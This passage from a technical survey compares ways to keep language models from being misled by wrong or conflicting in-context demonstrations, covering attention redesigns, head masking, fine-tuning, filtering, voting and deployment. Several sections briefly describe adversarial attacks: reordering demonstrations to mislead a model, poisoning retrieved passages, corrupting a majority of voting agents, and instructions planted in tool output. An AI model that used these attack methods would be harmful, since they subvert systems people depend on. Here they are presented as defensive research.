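In *Rethinking Invariance in In-Context Learning*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present InvICL, a method designed specifically for demonstrations. They point out that order-independence alone is of little use, because a model that always gives the same answer has it too. InvICL is order-independent and also lets the model encode each demonstration in the context of the others. This matters when demonstrations conflict, because a model can identify the line 7 ? 2 = 5 as the exception only by comparing it with the other lines, which is harder in designs that encode every demonstration separately.

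Letting all the demonstrations attend to one another creates a problem in training. The model learns by predicting each demonstration's label, and it could get that label from the other demonstrations, which have already attended to it. InvICL avoids this by putting the demonstrations in the prompt twice. In the first copy, each demonstration attends only to itself. In the second, each attends to the first copies of all the others. The question attends to the second copy. Every demonstration also starts at the same position number.

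Fang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) to work with this attention pattern. Shuffling eight demonstrations changed 25% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of InvICL's. InvICL's average accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 41.9% for an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning. On tasks from unfamiliar domains, the figures were 48.4% and 43.6%. Inference took about as long as before, and doubling the input from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised memory use by 14%. Changing only the position numbers, without the other half of the design, lowered accuracy in one setting from 43.4% to 38.4%.

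Other designs have proofs of order-independence. *Set-LLM* (2025) handles prompts that mix ordinary text with unordered sets, and *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) presents a learner that gives the same prediction for any order of its labelled examples. Causal attention may be hard to work around without such changes. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simplified transformer with causal attention can't learn to undo a shuffle. Removing the causal mask raised accuracy on that task from chance level to nearly perfect.

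### Equal positions don't give the majority more weight

An order-independent model can have zero position bias, the variance in damage across positions, and still be wrong every time. Suppose a model answers 6 ? 3 with 3 when the subtraction line comes third among four demonstrations, and with 9 when it comes anywhere else. This model follows the wrong rule in six of the 24 possible orders. An order-independent model must give the same answer in all 24, but that answer can be 3.

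This can happen because attention still depends on content. Suppose the heads give the subtraction line 0.4 of their attention and each of the three addition lines 0.2, and the subtraction line's signal is twice as strong. Subtraction then contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and addition 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, whatever the order. PINE could make this worse if the subtraction line has the highest importance score, because it would always move that line closest to the question, where rotary encoding favours it.

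Adding correct demonstrations may help less than their number suggests. Gao and Gao found that each label-reading head divides a roughly fixed amount of attention among the matching examples, however many there are. If rule-reading heads do the same and weigh every line equally, going from three correct lines out of four to seven out of eight raises the correct rule's share only from 75% to 87.5%. The late heads still have to turn that share into an answer.

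Order-independence can also remove useful information. In the drug-dose example, a hospital might list its cases from oldest to newest, so the order is a clue to which guideline is current. An order-independent model would need the dates written in the cases to identify the current guideline. But order-independence also makes testing simpler, because a given wrong demonstration does the same damage at every position.

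### Subtracting attention to irrelevant text

*Differential Transformer* (2024) addresses the attention that heads waste on irrelevant text. Each head computes two sets of attention weights, called maps, and subtracts one from the other:

$$o=\left[\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)-\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)\right]V$$

*Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys for each map, *V* holds the values that both maps share, and *λ* is a number that the model learns. Suppose a head attends to three tokens: the answer 13 from an addition line, the answer 5 from the subtraction line, and "parking" from an irrelevant sentence. With *λ* = 0.5, the weights might be as follows.

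| Token | First map | Second map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| parking | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The subtraction removes "parking" but leaves the 5 with as much weight as the 13. To remove the 5 as well, the second map would have to attend to it much more than to the 13. It could learn this only if training rewarded it for recognising a line that contradicts the others, and training on ordinary text may seldom do that.

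Differential attention has been shown to reduce the effects of irrelevant text and of the order of demonstrations. In a 3-billion-parameter model retrieving a fact from the end of the context, it raised the attention weight on that fact from 0.09 to 0.40 and lowered the weight on irrelevant text from 0.49 to 0.01. With many demonstrations in the prompt, it raised average accuracy on four classification datasets by between 5.2% and 21.6%. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst orders of the same demonstrations. Two successors, *DINT Transformer* (2025) and *Shared DIFF Transformer* (2025), report even smaller gaps. The order tests did not make any of the demonstrations wrong.

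An operator can't add differential attention to an existing model by editing a few weights. The original study trained its models from scratch, one of them on a trillion tokens, and measured 5% to 12% lower throughput than with an ordinary transformer. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (2025), which works on adapting the idea to trained models, found much higher computation and peak memory use in practice.

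### Gates and temperature

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a gate after each head has blended what it read. The gate depends on the token that is reading:

$$\tilde z_i=z_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g)$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the head's weighted sum of value vectors at position *i*, and the matrix *W<sub>g</sub>* is learned. Values of *σ* near zero block the output. Unlike a fixed mask, a gate can turn a head off on one prompt and leave it active on another. In principle, the gate could learn to close when demonstrations conflict. But it acts after the head has mixed the subtraction line with the addition lines, so it can remove the wrong rule and keep the right one only if the two rules occupy different entries of the vector.

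Gating also changes what heads do with spare attention. Ordinary attention weights must add up to one, so heads often put the excess on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The label-reading heads in Gao and Gao's circuit do this when no label has appeared twice. Models with the gate, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, had no such sink, so a list of heads from an ordinary transformer may not be useful for a gated one.

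A simpler change is to divide the attention scores by a temperature before the softmax. The head in the earlier example gave 0.6 of its attention to the wrong answer, 5, and 0.1 to each of the three right ones. If its last 0.1 went to one other token, doubling the temperature would lower the weight on the wrong answer to 0.38 and raise the combined weight on the right ones from 0.3 to 0.47. The engineer doesn't need to know which line is wrong. But a higher temperature also moves attention to irrelevant tokens, and a long prompt has many of them.

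*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) tested this approach with wrong labels in demonstrations. The questions came from a science dataset, and the wrong answers came from the supporting passage. A model can often answer such questions from the passage or from its training, so the task is easier than inferring a hidden operation.

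### Training the heads that read demonstrations

Fine-tuning can change where heads attend without a new architecture. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, train a model on its attention weights instead of its answers. Their method, ABFT, looks at the last token of the prompt and selects heads that already give much of their attention to the demonstrations' labels. It then adjusts the query and key matrices to reduce this loss for each selected head:

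$$\mathcal L=A\sum_{i\in I^-}\alpha_i+B\sum_{i\in I^+}(1-\alpha_i)$$

Here *α<sub>i</sub>* is the attention to label *i*, *I*<sup>+</sup> is the set of labels that match the correct answer, and *I*<sup>−</sup> is the set of all other labels. *A* starts at 0.5 and *B* at 1. If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the only matching label and 0.3 to the other labels combined, the loss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.75. Moving 0.1 of attention from the wrong labels to the matching one lowers the loss to 0.60.

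Training used 512 prompts and 32 update steps on a single GPU. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on eight classification datasets rose from 66.6% to 80.2%, and the consistency of its predictions across different sets of demonstrations rose from 77.0% to 92.0%. Cho and colleagues also tested prompts in which no demonstration had the correct label. Accuracy on these rose from 13.5% to more than 55% after training, so the trained model copied the available labels less often.

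The method somewhat reduced accuracy on datasets not used for training. Cho and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on the final answers, using compressed versions of four models. The table shows accuracy for two of these models on the training datasets and on other datasets.

| Model | Training | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 66.0% | 66.0% |
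| | On answers | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| | ABFT | 72.5% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| | On answers | 82.1% | 62.2% |
| | ABFT | 79.6% | 65.0% |

ABFT was faster and did less harm than ordinary fine-tuning, but a ten-point loss in the larger model is still serious for a system with several uses.

ABFT also assumes that the right answer appears among the demonstrations' labels. In the arithmetic puzzle it doesn't, so *I*<sup>+</sup> is empty and training would push attention away from every demonstration's answer. ABFT suits triage better because the retrieved cases usually include the right urgency level. But the loss rewards attention to every case labeled with that level, including any given that label by mistake.

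In *Interpret and Improve In-Context Learning via the Lens of Input-Label Mappings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned only 32 of the 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B. To find heads that map inputs to labels, they identified a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to task words such as "happy" and "sad". They shifted the activations of one head at a time along that direction and measured the change in the correct label's logit. About 5% of heads had a strong effect. Swapping these heads' attention between the classes cut performance by 90%.

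The training data came from 17 classification datasets, with arbitrary labels replacing the natural ones. Sun and colleagues report larger gains than from fine-tuning the whole model, and they report that the model kept its general abilities. Arbitrary labels force the model to learn from the prompt, which should help with tasks like the one about "zandolex". They may also make it follow wrong demonstrations more closely, so an operator would need to test both effects.

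### Training on bad prompts

A model can also practise on the kind of prompt that causes errors. *PEARL* (2025) does this for order. A second network proposes the most damaging order *π* of the demonstrations *D*, and the language model, with weights *θ*, learns to answer correctly despite it:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\left[\max_\pi\;\mathcal L_\theta\big(y\mid \pi(D),x\big)\right]$$

Before this training, an attacker could mislead a Llama-3 model in nearly 80% of attempts just by reordering the demonstrations. *PEARL* reports gains of up to 40% on prompts with many more demonstrations than the training prompts contained. The same method could in principle search for the demonstration whose corruption would do the most damage, but *PEARL* does not report results for this.

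*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) is closer to the problem of corrupted demonstrations, though it uses small transformers and artificial data. With 20% or 40% of the demonstrations' labels flipped, the models still learned to answer new questions correctly, as long as the training questions were labeled correctly. When 20% of the training questions' labels were also flipped, accuracy in one setting stayed near 50%, which is chance for two classes. This suggests that a hospital could use unchecked records as training demonstrations, but that clinicians should review the answer to each training question.

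Small models without such practice can be fragile. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), models predicted the values of mathematical functions from 39 examples. Adding random error to ten of the examples clearly increased the prediction error regardless of their position, even in a model trained specifically to combine functions. *From Compression to Expression* (2025), by contrast, found that performance fell little until about 40% of demonstrations were wrong. The difference may come from the tasks, since a numerical error shifts a prediction gradually, while a few wrong labels may leave the most likely class unchanged.

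None of these experiments trained a full-sized language model to resist one demonstration that follows a different rule. A suitable training set would pair clean and corrupted versions of the same prompt, with the same correct answer for both. As in head selection, some prompts would need a correct example that differs from the others, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore every exception.

### Retraining, a new forward pass or a fixed mask

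The approaches differ in what an operator has to control and how easily the operator can undo the change.

| Approach | Access needed | Cost | How to undo it | Closest evidence on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed head mask | Weights | None at run time | Restore the saved weights | Accuracy changes of −0.03% to 11.12%, in relative terms, with one wrong rule |
| PINE | Attention code in every layer | About 2 to 8 times the run time | Switch it off | Reordered responses and documents |
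| InvICL | Attention code and weights | Short fine-tuning; some extra memory | Return to the original model | Reordered demonstrations |
| Differential attention | Pretraining | Training from scratch; slower processing | Use another model | Reordered demonstrations |
| ABFT | Weights and labelled prompts | 512 prompts and 32 steps | Restore the saved weights | Different sets of demonstrations |
| Training on corrupted prompts | Weights and reviewed answers | Depends on the model and data | Restore the saved weights | Flipped labels in small transformers |

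Only the fixed mask has been tested directly on a language model with a contradictory rule in one demonstration, and its gains were mostly small. If a model is much more vulnerable at some positions than others, an operator could reasonably try PINE next, because it needs no training and can be switched off for a single prompt. The paired test would show whether PINE lowers the average damage or only spreads it evenly across positions.

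Training on corrupted prompts addresses the conflict itself, so it has the best chance of a larger improvement, but it needs the most new evidence. Fine-tuning may change what the masked heads do, and PINE changes the inputs to every head, so an engineer who combined either one with an existing head mask would have to select the heads again and repeat the damage tests.

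## Comparing head interventions with fixes to the prompt

Masking heads requires access to the model's weights, and its gains on conflicting demonstrations have mostly been small. An operator can instead change the prompt by dropping doubtful demonstrations, running the model on each one separately and taking a vote among the answers, or warning the model about errors. These fixes work with any model that accepts text, so masking is worthwhile only if it works better than they do.

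### Filtering out doubtful demonstrations

The simplest filter relies on the model's own confidence. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text of *T* tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right)$$

If wrong answers are more surprising than right ones, the demonstrations with the highest perplexity are the most likely to be wrong. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024) tested this with Llama-2-7B on four datasets. Wrong answers raised perplexity only slightly, so a single threshold separated good and bad demonstrations poorly. The paper proposes ranking each demonstration's perplexity against that of similar demonstrations instead. Neither the threshold nor the ranking helps much with the arithmetic puzzle, because 7 ? 2 = 5 is as plausible as 7 ? 2 = 9 when the operation is unknown.

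Checking demonstrations against each other suits the puzzle better. The operator hides one answer at a time and asks the model to predict it from the other lines. With the 5 hidden, the model should predict 9 from the three addition lines, which exposes the mismatch. But when the operator hides the 14 in 8 ? 6 = 14, the subtraction line, still in the prompt, may mislead the model into answering 2. The filter would then flag a correct line. It would also discard the one up-to-date case in the drug-dose example.

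Agreement is a poor guide when many labels are wrong in the same way. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of 400,000 labelled documents with frequent, systematic errors. Automated error-detection tools train a model on the labels, then flag those to which the model assigns a low probability. Here the model learned the mistaken convention and assigned a high probability to the wrong labels. A hospital whose staff habitually overrate the urgency of one complaint would have the same problem.

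A second language model can bring in outside knowledge. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find wrong categories among 1,000 product listings, half of them mislabelled. A single model found 38% of the errors, and 66% of its flags were correct. Three copies with different roles, voting together, found 45%, and 85% of their flags were correct. Under earlier, neutral instructions, the model found no errors because it tended to agree with the existing label. A third version scored almost perfectly, but it measured how far the given category was from the true category, which an operator doesn't know.

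Those figures imply that the three-model version also flagged about 8% of the correct labels. If only one record in ten is wrong, it would flag about 117 of every 1,000 records, 72 of them correct. Removing all the flagged records would lower the error rate from 10% to 6.2%, and the chance that a prompt with four randomly chosen records contains an error would fall from 34% to 23%. That is a useful reduction if the store is large enough to lose the correct records, but most of the errors would remain.

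Filtering can restore much more when the model can check the content itself. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models wrong draft solutions and asked them to solve the same problems. On ten competition problems, each attempted 16 times, GPT-OSS-120B scored 66.3% without a draft and 43.8% with one. Filtering the draft first raised the score to 63.8%. The sample is small, and a mathematical draft contains steps that a model can verify, while a lone line such as 7 ? 2 = 5 does not.

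Qiu and colleagues found that correct demonstrations can also lower accuracy, so even a perfect filter for errors would leave some harmful ones. An alternative is to select demonstrations by their estimated effect on a model's predictions, as *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) does for pools with deliberately flipped labels.

### Voting over separate demonstrations

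Voting puts a wrong demonstration in a separate prompt from the others. In the running example, the operator makes four prompts, each with one demonstration and the question 6 ? 3.

| Demonstration | Rule that fits | Answer to 6 ? 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `8 ? 6 = 14` | Addition | 9 |
| `3 ? 5 = 8` | Addition | 9 |
| `7 ? 2 = 5` | Subtraction | 3 |
| `9 ? 4 = 13` | Addition | 9 |

The answer 9 wins by three votes to one. The subtraction line now affects only one vote, no matter how much attention the heads would have given it in a shared prompt.

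The drawback is that the model has to infer the rule from a single example. Suppose each addition run gives 9 in 90% of cases and the subtraction run always gives 3. All three addition runs are right in 72.9% of cases, and exactly two are right in another 24.3%. When exactly two are right, 9 wins the vote only if the mistaken run gives something other than 3. The vote's accuracy is therefore between 72.9% and 97.2%, depending on how often the mistaken run gives 3.

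An ambiguous line such as 2 ? 2 = 4 causes a different failure, because a run given only this line may add or multiply, answering 9 or 18. If two of the three addition lines are ambiguous and both runs multiply, 18 wins with two votes against one each for 9 and 3, even though addition fits three of the four lines and multiplication only two. The vote loses this information because each run produces a single answer before the evidence from the lines is combined.

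If the interface reports probabilities, the operator can add their logarithms instead of counting votes:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_i\log P_i(y)$$

Suppose a clear line gives its own rule a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, while an ambiguous line gives addition and multiplication 0.475 each and subtraction 0.05. Addition then beats multiplication by 18 to 1. A floor on the probabilities is advisable because, without one, a single run that gives the right answer a probability near zero can eliminate it.

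Groups of demonstrations give each run more to learn from, but the groups shouldn't overlap much. Splitting eight demonstrations into four separate pairs limits one wrong demonstration to one of the four votes. Using every possible pair from four demonstrations gives six votes, three of which include the wrong demonstration.

### When most of the votes are wrong

A vote amplifies an error that most of the voters share. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) shows this with groups of five agents, some of which received a private message recommending the same wrong answer. On a task of tracking swapped objects, groups of Llama-3.3-70B agents scored 93.0% with two corrupted members and 0.8% with three.

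A more sophisticated way of counting can't avoid this. Suppose three agents answer A and two answer B. If two agents are corrupted, A is right, and if three are corrupted, B is right, but the five answers are identical in both cases. A rule that treats all agents the same and all answers the same, and picks A more than half the time in the first case, must also do so in the second, where A is wrong.

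How often this matters depends on the error rate. If each prompt has five records and errors are independent, most of the records would be wrong in 0.9% of prompts at an error rate of 10%, and in 19% at the 32.2% that Sax and colleagues measured for triage. A guideline change would make such prompts even more common.

The paper's remedy is to let the agents share their reasoning before they answer. They take turns adding up to 100 tokens to one solution, and the group votes over five such solutions. With three corrupted agents, accuracy on the tracking task rose from 0.8% to 89.1%. Across five models and six benchmarks, the average gain with a corrupted majority was 25.1 points, and running time rose by about 10% in one test. But mixing the agents' text exposes good runs to bad ones. With two corrupted agents, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy on algebra problems fell from 81.2% to 64.1%.

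These gains depend on the clean agents being able to show that an answer is wrong. In triage, an agent could cite the guidelines, but in the arithmetic puzzle, an agent that has seen only an addition line has no argument against one that has seen only a subtraction line.

### Guaranteed limits on bad inputs

Separate runs make it possible to prove how many bad inputs an answer can survive. If each demonstration affects one vote and the runs involve no randomness, changing *k* demonstrations can take at most *k* votes from the leader and give them to the runner-up. With *v*<sub>1</sub> votes for the leader and *v*<sub>2</sub> for the runner-up, the answer can't change as long as

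$$v_1-v_2>2k$$

A seven-to-one majority holds after any two changes, but a single change could turn the three-to-one majority in the running example into a tie. The guarantee covers only the stability of the vote, so a unanimous vote can still be wrong.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built the first defence with provable guarantees against corrupted passages for systems that retrieve documents. The defence divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, generates an answer from each and combines the answers using keywords or next-token probabilities. For some questions, they could prove a minimum answer quality even when an attacker knows the defence and inserts a limited number of passages.

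Generating several answers is expensive, and Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, avoid it by combining the texts before the model answers. Their method turns every subset of *n* retrieved texts into a vector and finds the subset whose vector lies closest to more than half of the others. It then passes on a weighted average of the texts in that subset. With *K* texts, of which *ε* are bad, the guarantee requires clean subsets to be in the majority:

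$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

Eight texts form 56 subsets of three. One bad text leaves 35 clean subsets, and two leave only 20. The guarantee holds with one bad text but not with two, whereas a simple majority vote over eight separate runs could tolerate three.

In a test with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the method scored 71% and the attacker's answer appeared in 1% of cases. The proof limits how far the combined vector can move, but a small movement can still change an answer. The lines 7 ? 2 = 5 and 7 ? 2 = 9 differ by one digit and probably have very similar vectors, so we can infer little about the arithmetic puzzle from this kind of guarantee.

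### Using fewer demonstrations

Using fewer demonstrations makes a prompt less likely to contain an error, but more likely to have errors in at least half of its demonstrations. If one in ten demonstrations is wrong, a prompt with eight has a 57% chance of containing an error, and a prompt with one has a 10% chance, though it then has no correct example to offset the error. At least half the demonstrations are wrong in about 5% of prompts with four and 0.5% of prompts with eight. A short list is therefore better for a model that is easily misled by a single error, while a long list is better for a model or a vote that follows the majority.

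*From Compression to Expression* found that an incorrect demonstration made the model's internal representation of the task less distinct, and that this effect gradually faded as more correct demonstrations followed. Errors late in the list also did more damage than early ones. Dropping the last few correct examples could therefore make an earlier mistake more harmful.

Removing every demonstration sometimes helps models trained to reason at length, but on the hidden operation it would leave them guessing.

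### Warning the model

A warning takes only one sentence, but a model can still follow something it has identified as wrong. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and told them to verify each draft before solving the problem. Wrong drafts still typically lowered accuracy by 10% to 20%. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on one set of problems, and GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on another.

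In a second test, the prompt said the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. Accuracy still dropped substantially on most benchmarks. On a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24, the models' new solutions also resembled the rejected draft more closely than solutions written without it did. An operator with unchecked demonstrations can give only a weaker warning, that some of them may be wrong. The effect may be smaller with demonstrations, though, because a draft of the same problem may influence a model more than an example with different numbers.

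Warnings worked better against false facts. When Li and colleagues told models to answer only from memory, average accuracy after a false sentence rose from 11.0% to 70.1% in Llama-3-8B and from 11.3% to 29.6% in Gemma-2B. After a false but coherent paragraph, Llama-3-8B reached only 3.7% with the same instruction. The instruction can't help with the arithmetic puzzle.

### Hiding old context in agents

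Agents can also drop old material automatically. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced tool results from before the last five turns with placeholders, but kept the agent's reasoning and its record of tool calls. The agent could reopen hidden pages. They tested models of 4 to 284 billion parameters.

With a weak search engine, hiding pages raised three smaller models' scores by only 6.2 to 6.6 points, because the context held little useful evidence to bring out. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a middling model, gained the most, rising from 62.9% to 74.6% with a strong search engine. Stronger models could already ignore most of the clutter. Tongyi-DeepResearch lost 1.1 points, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 on a different benchmark. Hiding pages also made agents search more. On the first benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B made 68.7 extra tool calls per question but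 gained only 0.1 points.

This method removes old text whether or not it is wrong. That suits the drug-dose example, where the old cases follow the outdated guideline. But it would leave a recent mistake in place. It also keeps the agent's reasoning visible, including any false conclusion the agent drew from a page before that page was removed.

### How head masks compare

| Method | Access | Model runs | Effect on clean prompts | Closest evidence |
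|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed head mask | Weights | One | Between +1.2 and −10.7 points on factual questions with two masks of 80 heads; unknown for conflicting demonstrations | Relative gains of up to 11.12% with one wrong rule |
| Filter using a second model | Text | One, plus three checks per record in advance | Removes about 8% of correct records | Found 45% of wrong product labels |
| Vote over single demonstrations | Text | One per demonstration | Weaker evidence in each run; loss unknown | 93.0% with two of five agents corrupted, 0.8% with three |
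| Warning | Text | One | Unknown | From 11.0% to 70.1% after a false sentence in Llama-3-8B |
| Hiding old tool results | Agent software | Often dozens of extra tool calls | Losses of up to 4.8 points in strong models | Search tasks, with gains of up to 11.7 points |

There is no evidence on how well any of the prompt fixes works when one demonstration breaks the rule, and Jiao and colleagues didn't compare their mask with any of them. For prompts with irrelevant text, deleting the text would recover more than the 57% that Kukreja and colleagues achieved.

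No published study appears to directly compare head interventions with prompt fixes on conflicting demonstrations. In the closest test, Li and colleagues compared their instruction with head interventions on the same false facts. After a false sentence, Llama-3-8B scored 70.1% with the instruction, 78.1% with pruned heads and 84.2% with JuICE. The head interventions had a clear advantage in Gemma-2B and after false paragraphs.

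Two features of that test favour the head interventions. First, it used base models, which are not specifically trained to follow instructions, so a deployed assistant might respond better to a warning. Second, without false context, the scores with the instruction are identical to the unmodified model's on all six kinds of fact. They were probably copied from the unmodified model's results, which would mean that nobody measured the instruction's effect on clean prompts.

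### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would run every method on the same Operator Induction questions with eight demonstrations. The prompts should contain zero, one, two or five wrong lines, and some should include ambiguous lines. Llama-3.2-3B is a natural model to test first because masking helped it most, and a larger instruction-tuned model should follow. Deleting the wrong lines would show what a perfect filter could achieve.

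Researchers should tune each method on a separate set of questions. Zheng and Shi chose the size of their mask by weighing recovery against harm to performance on clean prompts, and researchers can use the same procedure to set a filter's threshold or choose the wording of a warning. The methods should also use the same amount of computation. A vote over eight demonstrations uses eight runs, so the intact and masked models should each get eight sampled answers and a vote. Otherwise, the extra runs alone might explain the vote's advantage.

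The comparison also needs about 860 independent questions to detect a three-point gap with 80% probability, if the two methods differ in correctness on 10% of questions. A second set of questions should give the model evidence that the dissenting line is right, because a vote does not use such evidence unless every run receives it. If the mask and the vote are then equally accurate, the mask still has the advantage of needing one run instead of eight.

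## Putting a head intervention into service where errors are costly

Before putting a head mask into service, an operator needs a way to run it, a rule for when to apply it, a maintenance plan and a fallback. Access to the model's weights comes first, because without it the operator can't run the mask and the other decisions don't arise.

### Who can edit the model

Only the developer of a closed model can change its attention heads, and a developer with many customers has reason to be cautious. A mask that helps one hospital's system ignore a faulty record could stop the same model from following another customer's unusual but correct example. In practice, masking is an option for operators who run an open model themselves or use a hosting company that accepts edited weights.

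Switching from a closed model to an open one just to mask heads is rarely worthwhile. If the closed model answers 88% of an operator's test questions correctly and the open one answers 80%, a mask that adds two points still leaves the open model six points behind.

Permanently zeroing heads is the easiest intervention to deploy, because the edited model runs in ordinary software. Interventions that act only on some prompts or positions need support from the program that runs the model. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, doesn't by itself let operators read or change attention heads while a model runs. The paper presents a plug-in from IBM that adds this ability and works with vLLM's standard server.

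The plug-in has components for recording the residual stream, recording queries and keys, and steering the model by altering the residual stream. It has no component for masking heads, so an engineer would have to write one, most quickly as a hook, which is a small function that runs after a chosen part of the model. Custom hooks work only in a slower mode where the GPU doesn't replay a prerecorded sequence of operations. A second plug-in, *vLLM-lens*, also supports probes and steering, but an engineer would have to edit its source code to add a head mask.

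The server processes many requests together, so a mask meant for one request must not affect the others. It is simpler to run an unedited copy and an edited copy of the model and send each request to one of them. For a model with 8 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, the second copy takes about 16 gigabytes of memory.

### Always on or only when needed

An operator cannot use a mask to identify which example is wrong, so the operator has to either leave the mask on for every prompt or switch it on when something suggests a conflict.

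A trigger reduces the harm to clean prompts. Suppose it switches the mask on for a share *T* of corrupted prompts and a share *F* of clean ones. If *G* is again the mask's gain on corrupted prompts and *L* its loss on clean ones, and both are the same whether or not the trigger would flag a prompt, the mask raises overall accuracy when the share *p* of corrupted prompts satisfies

$$p>\frac{FL}{FL+TG}$$

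If the mask is always on, *T* and *F* are both 1. With a gain of 6 points and a loss of 3, the formula then gives one prompt in three, the same result as before.

The model's own uncertainty is a weak trigger for the intervention, because Jiao and colleagues measured only a small rise in entropy while Qwen3-4B reasoned. Entropy averaged 0.0952 on clean prompts (standard deviation 0.0239) and 0.1161 on corrupted ones (standard deviation 0.0217). If these are roughly normal spreads across prompts, three possible thresholds would perform as follows.

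| Entropy threshold | Corrupted prompts caught | Clean prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.080 | 95% | 73% |
| 0.106 (midpoint) | 68% | 33% |
| 0.135 | 20% | 5% |

A cutoff at the midpoint misclassifies about a third of clean prompts and about a third of corrupted ones. In the example with a gain of 6 points and a loss of 3, using this cutoff lowers the share of corrupted prompts at which the mask breaks even from one in three to about one in five. If only one prompt in ten is corrupted, the mask still does more harm than good. The cutoff could perform worse in practice, because Jiao and colleagues don't state what the standard deviations cover. If they describe averages over many prompts, individual clean and corrupted prompts would overlap more.

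Also, the average is available only once the model has finished reasoning, so the operator would have to rerun more than a third of prompts with the mask on.

Entropy is no better for judging whether the mask worked, because a model can be confident in the wrong rule. Masking the top five susceptible heads lowered average entropy on corrupted prompts to 0.1120, and masking the top five vulnerability heads lowered it to 0.1148. Jiao and colleagues interpret these drops as a partial return of confidence.

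### Looking for conflict inside the model

Jiao and colleagues' linear probes, which detected both the right and the wrong operation on corrupted prompts, might provide a better trigger. An operator could flag any prompt on which two probes exceed a threshold. The signals appear while the model is processing the prompt, so the system could choose between the intact and masked models before either starts generating an answer.

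Jiao and colleagues suggest that their findings could help detect when demonstrations are misleading a model, but they report only average readings. Without figures for individual prompts, nobody can calculate how many conflicts such a detector would miss or how many clean prompts it would flag.

Their method also needs a probe for every possible rule. That is easy with three operations, but a hospital can't list every rule that links a patient's notes to an urgency level. Two retrieved cases with different levels don't conflict if the patients were in different conditions. The operator could instead train one probe to distinguish clean prompts from corrupted versions of the same prompts. Its training data would also need pairs in which one correct example replaces another. Otherwise, the probe might learn to detect any change in wording. The final test should use kinds of error absent from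 training.

Serving software supports this approach better than it supports masking. The plug-in that Ko and colleagues describe can record the residual stream at a chosen layer without leaving the fast mode. Its examples include a probe that estimates the risk of a false answer before the model produces its first token, and another that estimates whether an agent is about to follow an instruction planted in a tool's output. None of the examples detects conflicting demonstrations, but a probe that did could use the same recording component.

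Even a perfect conflict detector would show only that the examples disagree, and the operator would still have to decide which to trust. Masking is one possible response to a flag, but often not the best one.

### When the model or its software changes

A list of heads is specific to one version of one model. Within a version, head rankings can be very stable. When Kukreja and colleagues ranked intrusion heads using 1,000 random halves of their factual questions, the rankings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, however, shared just six of ten heads. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the only reason, so further training probably changed which heads matter.

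Quantisation, the usual way to compress a model, stores each weight with fewer bits. None of the head studies discussed here measured whether a mask keeps its effect after quantisation. Even if quantisation changes the model only slightly, it could alter which heads near the cut-off are selected, and small changes in the model's outputs could cancel a gain of one or two points. It is safest to compress the model first, then select the heads and run the tests on the compressed version.

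| Change | Risk | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Different heads matter | Head selection and all tests |
| Compression | Rankings shift slightly; small gains may vanish | Head selection and all tests on the compressed model |
| A new model | The old list has no meaning | Everything, starting with the paired test for damage |
| A new prompt layout or source of records | Heads attend to different positions | Accuracy and damage tests; head selection if the gain disappears |
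| New serving software | The server ignores the mask or applies it to the wrong heads | A fixed set of prompts with saved outputs |

Software failures are easy to overlook because a server that fails to apply the mask still produces fluent answers. The operator should save the logits from a few dozen prompts when the mask first passes its tests, then compare them with new logits from the same prompts after every update. Physically removing heads creates another risk, because later heads move down in number and a saved list that uses the old numbers would point to the wrong heads. The forum thread *ImportError for function find_pruneable_heads_and_indices* includes code that adjusts for this shift. The thread is about a pruning function that users of newer software have to copy from an older version.

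Operators have to select and test a mask again after every model update, so its benefit has to justify the repeated work. If they change models several times a year, a gain of one or two points on corrupted prompts may not be enough.

### When to hand the case to a person

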